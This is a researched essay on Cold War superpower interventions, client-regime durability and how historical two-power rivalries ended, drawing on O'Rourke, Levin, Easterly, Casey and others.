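Jacobo Arbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950 and promised to turn a nearly feudal economy into a modern capitalist one. His land reform let the government expropriate land on estates larger than 223 acres. The United Fruit Company, an American corporation, lost about 70 percent of its 566,000 acres and lobbied Washington for help. Arbenz also legalised the communist party and gave several communists government posts.

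O'Rourke doubts that the company's losses were the main reason for what followed. In a secret telegram, the State Department said its concern about communists would be just as great even if American business were not under attack. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles privately admitted it was "impossible to produce evidence clearly tying the Guatemalan government to Moscow". Officials mainly feared that Guatemala would set an example for its neighbours and weaken the region's support for the United States.

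The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had drafted a plan against Arbenz in 1951. President Truman approved it a year later and then called it off, fearing that it had leaked. Dwight Eisenhower revived it in 1953. The CIA used fake radio broadcasts, sabotage and letters to army officers to make it seem that a large liberation army was coming. In June 1954 an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, crossed the border with 480 followers. The Guatemalan army could have beaten them, but its officers feared an American invasion and refused to fight. They told Arbenz to resign, which he did on 27 June.

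A month earlier, Arbenz had received a shipload of weapons from Czechoslovakia, which American officials presented as proof of Soviet influence. But Eisenhower had already approved the operation, and Arbenz bought the weapons partly because he knew about it. Like Nagy's declaration of neutrality, the purchase was largely a response to the intervention it was later used to justify.

Castillo Armas reversed the land reform, banned opposing parties and took the vote away from people who could not read. He then won a plebiscite in which he was the only candidate.

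### Chile from 1970 to 1973

The United States began intervening in Chile well before Salvador Allende, a Marxist who led a coalition of socialists and communists, became president. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) describes how it tried to help Allende's opponents win in 1964, including by smuggling frozen meat into the country during a shortage. Allende lost that election but came first in September 1970 with about 36 percent of the vote, short of a majority, so Congress had to choose the president.

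President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende out of office in Chile. Its officers encouraged a military coup, but the army's commander, General René Schneider, insisted on obeying the constitution. Plotters tried to kidnap him in October and fatally shot him. The CIA had been in contact with them and had given weapons to another group with the same plan. Chile's Congress confirmed Allende two days after the shooting.

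In a secret memorandum that O'Rourke quotes, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger noted that the United States had publicly promised to respect free elections and stay out of its neighbours' affairs. But he warned that if it did nothing about Chile, Latin Americans and Europeans might conclude that it was indifferent or powerless in its own sphere of influence. He therefore saw American prestige at stake as well as Chile's alignment.

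The United States restricted loans to Salvador Allende's government in Chile and secretly paid opposition parties and newspapers. Chile also had soaring inflation, large strikes and a hostile majority in Congress. The armed forces seized power on 11 September 1973, and Allende killed himself. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people.

A Senate committee later found no hard evidence that the United States had directly assisted the 1973 coup in Chile. American money and pressure probably made a coup more likely, but the Chilean officers might have acted without them. Chile is therefore a weaker example of American control than Guatemala, where the CIA assembled and paid the invading force.

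### How many interventions were there?

O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change other countries' governments between 1947 and 1989. An attempt is covert if the United States did not publicly acknowledge its role, and overt if it openly used military force. She counts related plots against one country as a single attempt, and requires at least three primary documents for each. She leaves out secret aid that kept a friendly government in power, unless its purpose was to win an election.

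| Purpose | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a rival or break up its alliance | 23 | 2 |
| Stop a state from joining the rival's side | 25 | 1 |
| Keep a state in the region subordinate | 18 | 3 |

The covert figures add up to 66 rather than 64, apparently because they include abandoned American plans against Syria and Grenada. The 23 covert operations in the top row were mostly attacks on the Soviet camp, so the other two rows are better evidence of how the United States kept its own bloc together. Of the 64 covert attempts, 25 ended with an American-backed government in power. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64, and at least six were attempts to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government.

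Chile from 1962 to 1973 counts as one successful attempt in these figures, although that period includes the election Allende lost, the one he won and the coup. A "success" therefore doesn't always mean that American action decided the outcome.

O'Rourke studied the United States because so many of its records are public. She mentions nine Soviet regime changes in Eastern Europe after the Second World War, but these are not a full list of Soviet attempts comparable to her American one, so the two counts don't show that the United States interfered more.

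Levin's data cover both powers, but only their interventions in elections. He counts a case when a foreign government deliberately helps or hurts one side in a national election, at significant cost or risk to itself. Friendly remarks about a candidate do not count. He found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They took place in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national governments in those years, and nearly two-thirds were secret. Levin estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the data to 2014 and has 37.4 percent more cases, or about 161 in total.

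These totals also understate Soviet control. Communist governments in Eastern Europe did not hold competitive elections, so Levin had none to count there. The most frequent Soviet targets were West Germany, Finland and Italy.

### How the two blocs differed

Western Europeans and the Japanese could vote their governments out, and those governments could defy the United States on military matters. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command and told foreign troops to leave. The United States objected but withdrew its forces, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France stayed in the alliance, so this was a smaller step than Imre Nagy's 1956 declaration that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, but no Pact government could have expelled Soviet troops against Moscow's wishes. Only Albania, which Soviet forces could not easily reach by land, left the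 Pact during the Cold War.

But American leaders also tried to sway these voters. O'Rourke lists covert campaigns to influence elections in France, Italy and Japan, and Levin finds more American interventions in Italy (eight) and Japan (five) than anywhere else. Communists could still campaign openly, and in 1976 they won more than a third of the Italian vote. They never won control of the government in Italy or Japan, so nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted that result.

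In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake argues that some states have authority over others, not just the strength to coerce them. The dominant state provides protection and order, and the subordinate accepts limits on its choices. Lake treats hierarchy as a matter of degree, so these relationships can be compared by how many decisions the subordinate has given up. O'Rourke quotes him as saying that the bargain lasts only if subordinates believe the dominant state will not abuse its authority.

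This describes Western Europe fairly well, since its governments had asked for American protection and mostly wanted it to continue. It doesn't describe Hungary after 1956, where obedience depended on Soviet troops. Guatemala is closer to Hungary than to France in this respect. American officials knew they were breaking the rules they had agreed with Latin America, and O'Rourke argues that this was one reason they acted in secret.

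American leaders were much harsher in Latin America than in Western Europe. According to O'Rourke, this was because they backed democracy where they thought most of the population shared their interests, and a junta or dictator where they thought only a minority did. Parties friendly to the United States could usually win elections in Western Europe and Japan, but had just lost them in Guatemala and Chile. Western Europe's freedom therefore depended partly on how its people voted, as well as on American principles. The United States also needed strong, willing allies in Europe, while a Central American army added little to its strength.

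### Was the two-power system the cause?

Great powers policed their neighbours long before 1945. In 1849, when Europe had five great powers, Tsar Nicholas I sent a Russian army to crush a revolution in Hungary. O'Rourke lists ten cases in which the United States overthrew governments in Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean between 1909 and 1926, or about one every three years over the first third of the century. She counts 21 US operations to keep the region subordinate during the Cold War, or about one every two years. The two lists may not use the same rules, so the difference could be smaller or larger, but the United States was clearly intervening in this way before it had a Soviet rival.

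US intervention in Latin America was not inevitable. Franklin Roosevelt did not intervene there during his twelve years as president, even though Nazi Germany was a potential rival in the region. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that after the Second World War, American officials already wanted to dominate the hemisphere before the Soviet Union became their main concern. They worried about British, French and Swedish arms sales to South America.

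Soviet leaders had their own motive, which came from the Second World War. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union through Poland, Romania and Hungary, among other countries, and Stalin said he wanted governments there that were loyal to Moscow. He might have wanted this even if the United States had withdrawn from Europe in 1945.

The two-power rivalry greatly extended the range of intervention. About 50 of the American attempts in O'Rourke's data were meant to weaken the Soviet camp or stop other states from joining it, and most of these were in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Before 1945 the United States had rarely tried to choose governments so far from home. Because of the rivalry, leaders could also now see a small country's left-wing government as a future Soviet base even if, like Arbenz's, it had no known Soviet connections.

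When a superpower interfered in a foreign election, it was not usually reacting to interference by the other. Levin found only seven elections in which they backed opposite sides, including Italy in 1948 and Chile in 1970, though officials often claimed afterwards that the other superpower had been interfering too. He thinks the rivalry mattered more by shaping which foreign politicians each power considered dangerous.

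The United States kept changing governments by force after 1991, and Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine when it was no longer a superpower. With no communist rival to benefit from a left-wing victory, American leaders had less reason to prefer a dependable dictator to an unpredictable elected government, and in 1994 American troops restored Haiti's elected president. But this change had begun before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration funded pro-American democratic parties in Chile while Pinochet was still in power.

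## Did superpower sponsorship keep dictatorships in power?

Superpowers often supported friendly governments for decades after helping them into office. A government that depends on a foreign sponsor for arms, money or protection is a client regime. Many Cold War clients were dictatorships that might plausibly have fallen without their sponsors. If so, a rivalry between two powers can also prevent political change inside many smaller countries. In this section, stability mainly means the durability of the governments within each bloc, rather than that of the two-power system itself.

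### What a sponsor can supply

A sponsor's money lets a ruler pay soldiers and officials and buy off rivals. Arms and training help his army fight rebels, and intelligence helps him find out who is plotting against him. From 1957, for example, American and Israeli advisers helped the shah of Iran build his secret police. A sponsor can also send its own troops. When officers in Gabon overthrew President Léon M'ba in February 1964, French paratroopers put him back in office within days.

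Some of this help can backfire, because a dictator has to fear his own army as well as rebels and protesters. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* describes a connection between American training and military coups. A ruler can spend aid money on a bodyguard instead of the army, but he can't transfer an officer's skills to someone more loyal, so training strengthens the army relative to him.

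Foreign support can also make a ruler neglect his allies at home. After the United States and Britain helped the shah of Iran regain power in 1953, he gradually alienated landowners, merchants and clergy. With American backing and oil money, he seemed not to need them, but when huge crowds protested against him in 1978, few groups defended him.

### Did interventions make countries less democratic?

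*Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) studied 127 countries in five-year periods from 1950 to 1989. It counted an intervention when a superpower installed a leader, kept one in office or helped one fight an insurgency. The CIA helped install leaders in 24 of the countries, and the Soviet secret services did so in 16. The study then measured how much of the next five years each country spent under authoritarian rule.

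A leader who owes his job to a superpower has to repress that superpower's enemies, which is easier without elections or a strong parliament. On this view, both superpowers had reason to prefer dictators, even though one might expect a democratic superpower to spread democracy.

Simply comparing countries could be misleading, because superpowers may intervene where democracy is already failing. Easterly and colleagues controlled for how authoritarian each country already was, as well as its income, growth and region. They also used instruments, which are factors that affect where a superpower intervenes but should not affect democracy in any other way. For American interventions, they used distance from Moscow, since interfering close to Moscow was riskier. For Soviet interventions, they used whether a country lay inside the American security perimeter of May 1945, which covered the Americas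 and most of Western Europe. As a check, they ran a separate test with instruments from each country's earlier history.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each event changed the share of the next five years that a country spent under authoritarian rule.

| Event and method | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention, simple comparison with controls | +5 | +5 |
| Any intervention, geographic instruments | +24 | +24 |
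| Any intervention, instruments from the country's history | +9 | +11 |
| Installing a leader, instruments from the country's history | +12 | +16 |
| Giving up control, instruments from the country's history | −10 | −19 |

Easterly and colleagues describe the estimates in the second row as falls in democracy of 36 percent for the United States and 33 percent for the Soviet Union. These percentages seem to be relative to the average share of years under authoritarian rule, 66 percent, so percentage points are easier to interpret.

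In every row, the difference between the superpowers is not statistically significant. The size of the effect is much less certain. Distance from Moscow is a questionable instrument because the tests control separately for Africa, Asia and the Middle East but not for Latin America, which is far from Moscow and had a long history of military rule before the Cold War, so the measure may reflect older differences between Latin America and Europe. The test based on each country's history uses so many instruments that the standard check for invalid ones gave a perfect score, which econometricians treat as a warning sign.

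The results also depend on what counts as a democracy. Easterly and colleagues counted a country as a democracy only if a government had lost power after an election. This excludes countries with rigged elections, but also some with fair elections that the same party keeps winning, such as Botswana. With Polity instead, an index based on experts' judgments, the effect of American interventions in the main test was no longer statistically significant. Easterly and colleagues suspected that Polity was too generous to American clients. In 22 cases after an American intervention, it rated a country as a democracy when their own measure did not, compared with two cases after Soviet interventions.

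A later version of this research, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), had more cautious results. American interventions were still followed by significant declines in democracy. Soviet interventions had an effect of similar size, but it was no longer robustly significant. The harm was large if an intervention lasted a long time, but it faded once the intervention ended, so interventions don't seem to have set countries on a permanently different path.

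### Why did Soviet clients last longer?

A country can stay undemocratic while its rulers keep changing. The political scientist Adam Casey studied whether sponsorship kept particular regimes in power. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), he recalls wanting to examine systematically the common claim that foreign aid propped up autocrats.

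*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) used data on every authoritarian client regime from 1946 to 2010 and found that only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Clients of the United States, Britain and France had no clear advantage. Casey's later book, *Up in Arms*, covers 280 Cold War autocracies. The political scientist Steven Levitsky, in an endorsement on the Hachette Speakers Bureau website, writes that the book shows clients were more stable than other autocracies, but American-backed ones were far less stable than Soviet-backed ones. The two findings are compatible, because long-lived Soviet clients could raise the average for all clients.

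Casey explains the difference by coups. The Soviet Union made its clients adopt methods of controlling officers that it had developed for its own army:

- Political officers served alongside commanders and reported to the party.
- The security service, not the army, ran informers among the officers.
- The security or interior ministry had its own armed units, which could fight soldiers who rebelled.

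These methods make a coup hard to organise. Suppose a plotter has to approach ten officers one by one. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting him, he has about a 60 percent chance of keeping the plot secret. If informers raise the risk to 20 percent each, his chance falls to about 11 percent. Even if nobody talks, the other armed units may resist. Most soldiers don't want to be on the losing side of a coup, so doubt about the outcome may be enough to keep them from joining.

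Western sponsors usually tried to build armies like their own, with professional officers, a single chain of command and no party organisation. This works where officers accept civilian control. But in a dictatorship with no accepted way to change rulers, it can create an unmonitored group that is well able to seize power.

South Vietnam shows how a client's needs could conflict with its sponsor's. President Ngo Dinh Diem promoted loyal officers and kept good units near the capital to protect himself from a coup, while his American advisers wanted capable commanders and more troops fighting the communists. In November 1963 his generals overthrew and killed him, after American officials had told them that the United States would not try to stop a coup. Several more coups followed within two years, but South Vietnam remained undemocratic and dependent on the United States. American sponsorship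 could therefore harm democracy, as Easterly and colleagues found, without making any particular client regime safer.

The Soviet methods had their own risks. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built a separate presidential guard with Soviet help. Regular officers resented its privileges, which was one reason they overthrew him in 1966. A ruler who sets up a rival force may therefore be in most danger before it is strong enough to protect him.

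Casey's comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of Soviet sponsorship. Soviet troops were stationed in or near most of the Eastern European clients. The communist parties of Cuba and Vietnam had won power through their own revolutions, so their armies were loyal before Soviet advisers could do much. The United States may have been especially likely to help governments that were already in trouble.

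Even so, the way Soviet clients collapsed fits Casey's explanation. Party control should prevent coups but do little against mass protests, and in 1989 most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell to protests and negotiations rather than coups. Party control also works only on people, so it would matter less if a ruler could replace soldiers with AI.

### What happened when the rivalry ended?

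The end of the Cold War was something like a natural experiment, because many clients lost their sponsor at about the same time for reasons they did not control. Soviet troops had restored obedient governments in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev did not send troops. By the end of that year, communist rule had ended or was ending in all six of the Soviet Union's remaining Warsaw Pact allies. These regimes had lasted about 40 years, and they are the strongest evidence that a sponsor can keep dictatorships in power.

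Afghanistan shows the effect of money and arms more clearly. President Mohammad Najibullah's government survived for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989, because Moscow kept sending supplies. The government also defeated a coup attempt by its defence minister in 1990. The supplies stopped around the start of 1992, and the government fell that April after a militia it could no longer pay changed sides.

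In Africa, the Soviet retreat also changed what Western donors could demand. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that threats to withhold aid from dictators were not credible during the Cold War. Suppose reform in a client state is worth 3 to a donor and keeping the client on its side is worth 10. If cutting off aid carries a 50 percent chance that the client joins the other side, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the reform is worth, so the donor won't risk it and the client knows this. Once the rival stops taking new clients, the expected loss falls to zero and the threat becomes credible.

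Dunning tested this by reanalysing an earlier study that had found a small positive effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. He split the period at 1987, when the Soviet Union was pulling back from the region, and found the effect only in the later years. *Aid Is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2015) found a similar break in data from 1973 to 2010. On average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War, although dictatorships of particular strategic importance could still use it to resist change afterwards.

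Both findings fit Dunning's argument about credible threats, but they don't rule out other explanations. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that closer monitoring by donors left African leaders with less money for their supporters, which forced them to grant political rights to their opponents. Benin fits this fairly well. By 1989 Mathieu Kérékou's officially Marxist government could not pay its civil servants, and strikes spread. A national conference in February 1990 took away most of his power, and he lost an election the next year. France, an important donor, encouraged him to give way, so credible threats may have played a part too.

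### Ethiopia and Zaire

Ethiopia had been an American client until officers overthrew its emperor in 1974. The new military government then turned to the Soviet Union. When Somalia invaded in 1977, the Soviet Union flew in large quantities of weapons and Cuba sent more than 10,000 soldiers. Ethiopia's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, later created a Soviet-style party and placed political officers in the army.

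By the late 1980s, Gorbachev's government was telling Mengistu that it would not supply his wars indefinitely. Senior officers tried to overthrow him in May 1989 while he was visiting East Germany. The coup failed, but his army kept losing ground to rebels in the north. He fled in May 1991, and the rebels took the capital a week later. The methods he had copied from the Soviet Union may have helped him survive the coup, but they were not enough for him to win the civil war.

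The rebels did not build a democracy. Their coalition ruled for almost three decades and became a major recipient of Western aid. *Aid and Authoritarianism in Africa* (Hagmann and Reyntjens 2016) collects case studies of Western donors supporting authoritarian governments on the continent in the name of peace and security. Foreign sponsors can have reasons to support a dictator even when they face no rival superpower.

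Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was a Western client. Mobutu Sese Seko took power in 1965 with American support. Rebels invaded from Angola in 1977 and again in 1978. Moroccan troops flown in on French aircraft helped drive them out the first time, and French and Belgian paratroopers helped the second time. Mobutu prevented coups by giving the best pay and equipment to a presidential division that he recruited largely from his home region, while leaving much of the regular army weak and often unpaid.

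Belgium and the United States cut most of their aid in 1990 and 1991. Mobutu legalised other parties but kept control of the central bank and his elite troops, and he played his opponents off against one another. Unpaid soldiers looted the capital in 1991. Mobutu stayed in power until May 1997, when rebels with Rwandan and Ugandan support overthrew him. Their leader, Laurent Kabila, did not hold elections either.

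Mobutu lasted more than six years after losing most of his Western aid, though France partly restored relations with him in 1994. His rule also shows that Western clients could ignore Western advice about their armies. He avoided a successful coup for more than 31 years, but the way he did so left the army unable to defend the country.

### Why the end of the Cold War is an imperfect test

Much else changed around 1989. Communism lost prestige everywhere, including in countries that had never had Soviet help, and successful protests in one country encouraged people in others. In *Aftershocks* (2017), Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden shifts of power among the leading states set off waves of regime change in the twentieth century. A rising power can impose its system on other countries and reward them for adopting it, but some countries copy the winner on their own. In a 2011 article using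 data going back to the nineteenth century, Carles Boix found that richer countries are more likely to be democratic, but that the strength of this relationship depends on which great powers dominate the international order. On both accounts, the identity and aims of the leading powers matter, as well as their number.

Many dictatorships also fell before the rivalry ended. Portugal, Spain and Greece became democracies in the 1970s, and the Philippines and most of South America followed in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War can't explain these changes, although a less tense rivalry may have helped in some cases.

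Other dictatorships lost their sponsor and survived. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s, and North Korea had a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, but both regimes stayed in power. So did the communist governments of Vietnam and Laos. In all four countries the party still controlled the army, a Soviet method that may have kept protecting rulers after Soviet aid stopped. But Cuba's and Vietnam's parties had come to power mainly through their own efforts, and North Korea still received some help from China. Mongolia had a Soviet-style army too, but its communist leaders resigned peacefully after protests in 1990, so a regime's survival also depended on whether its leaders were willing to use force.

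### Rivalry as a spur to reform

Fear of losing people to the other side could also push governments to treat them better. North Korea gave land to poor farmers in 1946, which pressured the South. American occupation authorities sold farms once owned by Japanese to South Korean tenants in 1948, and the new government soon limited most holdings to about three hectares. In Taiwan, the Nationalist government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop in 1949, then made landlords sell much of their land for resale to tenants in 1953. The Nationalist leaders had just lost mainland China to a communist army of peasants, and they owned little land in Taiwan themselves. American money and advisers supported the reforms.

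These reforms made many farmers better off, but they did not bring democracy. Taiwan stayed under martial law until 1987, and South Korea had authoritarian governments for most of the time before then. Satisfied farmers are less likely to rebel, so land reform may have helped the dictatorships last. In Guatemala, by contrast, the United States helped overthrow a president who had redistributed land, because it distrusted his communist allies. The rivalry therefore encouraged reform mainly where the superpower trusted the reformers.

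The rivalry also affected the United States. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak describes how Soviet propaganda publicised American segregation to newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was damaging American foreign policy, and the court ruled against school segregation two years later. Civil-rights activists did most of the work of ending segregation, but embarrassment abroad gave presidents another reason to act. Dudziak also shows that the Cold War narrowed the debate about race. The government took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism abroad and sympathised with the Soviet Union.

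### How much does sponsorship explain?

The estimates by Easterly and colleagues allow a rough calculation, which is not in their paper. The United States intervened in about 26 percent of the country-periods in their data, and the Soviet Union in about 11 percent. Let *u* and *s* be the effects of an American and a Soviet intervention on authoritarian rule in the next five years, and let *p* be the share of a change that carries over from one period to the next. If interventions continue at the same rate, they eventually add

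(0.26*u* + 0.11*s*) / (1 − *p*)

to the average share of years under authoritarian rule. With *p* at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, as in their results, this comes to about 9 percentage points using the simple comparison, 11 using each country's history, and 30 using the geographic instruments. The actual average was 66 percent, so interventions would explain between about a seventh and just under half of it. The lower figures are more believable because of the problem with Latin America. But the calculation assumes that interventions had the same effect everywhere, and it leaves out French sponsorship and ordinary aid.

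Individual countries also differed widely from the average. East Germany's government depended on Soviet troops and disappeared within about a year of losing their protection, while Vietnam's needed Soviet aid but survived with its own army and party. Losing a sponsor was most dangerous to regimes that had never built a reliable force of their own. When dictators fell in Ethiopia and Zaire, other authoritarian rulers replaced them.

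## How have two-power rivalries ended?

Soviet client regimes lost their sponsor because the Cold War was ending. Earlier rivalries between two great powers seldom ended so peacefully. Their endings give some idea of how durable two-power systems are and how often one state comes out dominant. In this section, "stability" mostly means that durability.

| Rivalry | Approximate length | How it ended | What followed |
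|---|---|---|---|
| Athens and Sparta | 478–404 BC, 74 years | Sparta defeated Athens | 33 years of Spartan dominance |
| Rome and Carthage | 264–146 BC, 118 years | Rome destroyed Carthage | Roman dominance |
| Rome or Byzantium and Persia | 53 BC–AD 651, 700 years | Exhaustion, then Arab conquest | An Arab empire beside a smaller Byzantium |
| Song China and Liao | 979–1125, 146 years | Long stalemate, then a new power destroyed Liao | Jin in the north, Song in the south |
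| France and the Habsburgs | 1519–1756, 237 years | New powers became more threatening | Five European great powers |
| United States and Soviet Union | 1945–1991, 46 years | Internal collapse | American dominance |

Only the last of these systems covered the world. The others were regional, and scholars disagree about whether some of them had two great powers.

### Defeat by the rival

Athens and Sparta had fought together against a Persian invasion, but Athens then turned its maritime allies into an empire, and Sparta led an alliance of land powers. In 446 BC they agreed to thirty years of peace, but war broke out after fifteen. The war turned against Athens after it lost an army and a fleet in Sicily in 413. Persia then paid for a Spartan fleet, which destroyed Athens' remaining fleet in 405.

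Athens surrendered the next year and lost its empire and almost all its ships. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused, perhaps to keep a counterweight to Thebes. Thebes broke Spartan power in 371 anyway, and Macedon defeated both Thebes and Athens in 338. After the two-power system ended, Sparta was the leading state for only a generation.

Many scholars, including Copeland, treat Greece in this period as bipolar. That description is accurate only if one leaves Persia out of the system, because Persia was larger and richer than either Athens or Sparta, and its money helped decide the war.

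Carthage did much worse in its rivalry with Rome. It lost Sicily in the first war. The second, in which Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC, ended in 201 with a peace that limited Carthage to ten warships and barred it from waging war without Roman consent. Carthage was no longer a great power, but Rome still destroyed the city in 146 and enslaved about 50,000 survivors.

Motin reports an argument by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose that a weakening power in a two-power system is unlikely to survive for long, because no other state can correct the imbalance. Carthage fits this argument well, since no state was both able and willing to protect it after 201 BC. Athens fits less well, because its enemy chose to let it survive.

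Historians usually accept that Rome and Carthage dominated the western Mediterranean. The eastern half had its own great powers, and Motin treats it as a separate system of three kingdoms. The historian Arthur Eckstein instead describes the whole Mediterranean as one system with several competing powers. The two halves were becoming connected by 215 BC, when Hannibal allied with the king of Macedon.

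### Conquest from outside

Rome and Persia were rivals for about 700 years, if we count successive dynasties as the same power. Parthian kings ruled Persia until AD 224 and Sasanian kings after that. The eastern Roman empire, known as Byzantium, continued the rivalry after the western empire fell.

Rome and Persia each repeatedly suffered defeats that might have destroyed a closer or smaller rival. Roman armies captured the Persian capital several times, and the Persians captured a Roman emperor in 260. But neither could easily hold the other's central territory, so the loser usually had time to recover.

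The last war between Byzantium and Sasanian Persia began in 602. Persia conquered Syria and Egypt, and its army reached the shore opposite Constantinople. The emperor Heraclius then invaded Persia with Turkic allies, and in 628 Persian nobles overthrew their king and made peace. The old frontier was restored, but 26 years of war had drained both states of money and soldiers. Within fifteen years, Arab armies had taken Syria and Egypt from Byzantium and conquered most of the Persian heartland. The last Sasanian king died in 651.

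Exhaustion was probably not the only cause, because plague had hit both empires and Persia had gone through a string of rulers after 628. The new order had more than one major power. *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization*, by the political scientist David Wilkinson, classes the region from Europe to the Near East as tripolar in 700 and multipolar later in that century.

Most historians accept Rome and Persia as the two great powers of the Near East, at least from the third century. But nomadic peoples such as the Huns and Turks could seriously threaten both, so even this case was not perfectly bipolar.

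The rivalry between Song China and Liao, the Khitan empire to its north, was much quieter. After failing to conquer each other, they made a treaty in January 1005. Song agreed to pay 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year, and the two emperors addressed each other as brothers. The peace lasted for more than a century.

The rivalry between Song and Liao ended because of a third people, the Jurchen, who had been subjects of Liao. They founded the state of Jin in 1115, and Song allied with them in the hope of recovering land from Liao. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, recounts that Jin destroyed Liao in 1125, then captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, in 1126–1127. Song moved its government south and later made annual payments to Jin. A century after that, Song again helped a newcomer remove its rival and was again left facing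 a more dangerous one. It helped the Mongols finish off Jin, and the Mongols then began conquering Song.

Wilkinson does not count this long peace as bipolar. He codes East Asia as bipolar in 975, tripolar in 1000 and multipolar from 1025, because the Tangut state in the northwest and other powers had become important. He leaves Song off his list of great powers in 1025 and 1050 because it had to pay tribute to Liao and the Tanguts after losing wars to them.

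That last judgment is debatable. Wilkinson himself notes that Song was ten or twenty times the size of Liao, although Liao was militarily stronger. Many historians read the treaty of 1005 as a bargain between equals. But if the Tanguts were a great power, the best-known long peace between two powers took place in a system with at least three great powers.

### New rivals in Europe

The rivalry between France and the Habsburgs became severe after 1519, when Charles V, who already held lands in Spain, Austria, Italy and the Netherlands, became Holy Roman Emperor. His army captured the French king in 1525, yet France recovered. The first series of wars ended in 1559, after both crowns had defaulted on their debts. By then Charles had divided his lands between the Spanish and Austrian branches of his family, and France was about to fall into civil war.

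The wars resumed in the next century. A French prince inherited Spain in 1700, but France and Austria remained rivals until 1756, when they became allies without either having permanently defeated the other. Each now had a more important enemy. Austria wanted to recover land from Prussia, and France was already fighting Britain in North America.

Of the rivalries in this section, historians are least likely to call the one between France and the Habsburgs bipolar. The Ottoman Empire was at least as strong as France, besieged Vienna in 1529 and became a French ally. Hopf classifies part of the period before 1559 as bipolar, but Waltz and Mearsheimer saw several great powers in Europe throughout the rivalry.

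### Why did the Soviet Union give up?

Almost everyone accepts that the Cold War was bipolar, although Motin notes that some scholars call its second half tripolar because of China. He disagrees, because China could not yet be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack.

The Soviet economy was at most about 44 percent the size of the American one, so the Soviet Union had to spend almost 14 percent of its output on its armed forces to match American spending of 6 percent. Western estimates of Soviet military spending in the 1980s range from about 15 to 25 percent of output. The Soviet Union also sold cheap energy to Eastern Europe and supplied clients such as Cuba and Vietnam.

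This burden was easier to bear when the Soviet economy was growing fast. By the early 1980s, it was growing by around 2 percent a year or less, according to Western estimates. The price of oil, a main source of foreign currency, roughly halved in 1986.

Scholars disagree about how much these problems explain the Soviet retreat. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline left so few attractive options that even many Soviet conservatives went along with retrenchment. Lebow, who interviewed Mikhail Gorbachev and several of his advisers for *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, rejects structural explanations. Leonid Brezhnev had also faced a slowing economy but responded with more weapons and an invasion of Afghanistan.

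Economic strain explains why the Soviet Union needed to cut its commitments better than it explains how far and how fast the country retreated. A different leader could have cut aid to distant client states first and held Eastern Europe by force for some years.

Soviet leaders had become more reluctant to use force in Eastern Europe even before Gorbachev. In December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's communist government, Yuri Andropov told his colleagues that they could not risk sending troops, even if Solidarity took power. He worried about Western economic sanctions and thought the Soviet Union had to put itself first. Polish generals imposed martial law instead, so we don't know whether Soviet troops would have stayed out if Solidarity had taken power.

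Gorbachev made the restraint public in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that every country had a right to choose its own system and announced a cut of 500,000 troops. In June 1989, Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in Poland's upper house. Hungary opened its border to fleeing East Germans in September, and the Berlin Wall opened in November. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

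Intervening in Eastern Europe would have ruined Gorbachev's relations with the West and probably his reforms at home. He also seems to have expected reformed communist parties to keep much of their influence, so he did not knowingly choose to lose the whole bloc. He did not reject force everywhere. Soviet troops killed more than a hundred people in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius a year later.

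Nuclear weapons made the retreat much safer. Without them, a Soviet government that remembered the German invasion of 1941 would have had good reason to keep a buffer in Eastern Europe. By 1989 the Soviet Union could lose every ally and still destroy any country that attacked it. Kenneth Oye, and separately Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry, argued in the early 1990s that this security gave Soviet leaders room to reform and withdraw. Copeland's theory suggests that a declining power may be tempted to strike first, but nuclear weapons made that suicidal for the Soviet Union. They also kept the United States from using military force to exploit Soviet weakness.

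Soviet leaders already had a large nuclear arsenal in 1968, but they still invaded Czechoslovakia. They feared the end of communist rule as well as foreign invasion. Nuclear weapons meant the Soviet Union could lose the rivalry peacefully without being invaded, but its leaders accepted such a defeat only after their goals changed.

Some people in the West worried about the change. In a passage that Lebow quotes, Mearsheimer argued that the West had an interest in continuing the Cold War confrontation because the confrontation supported an order that he expected to keep the peace.

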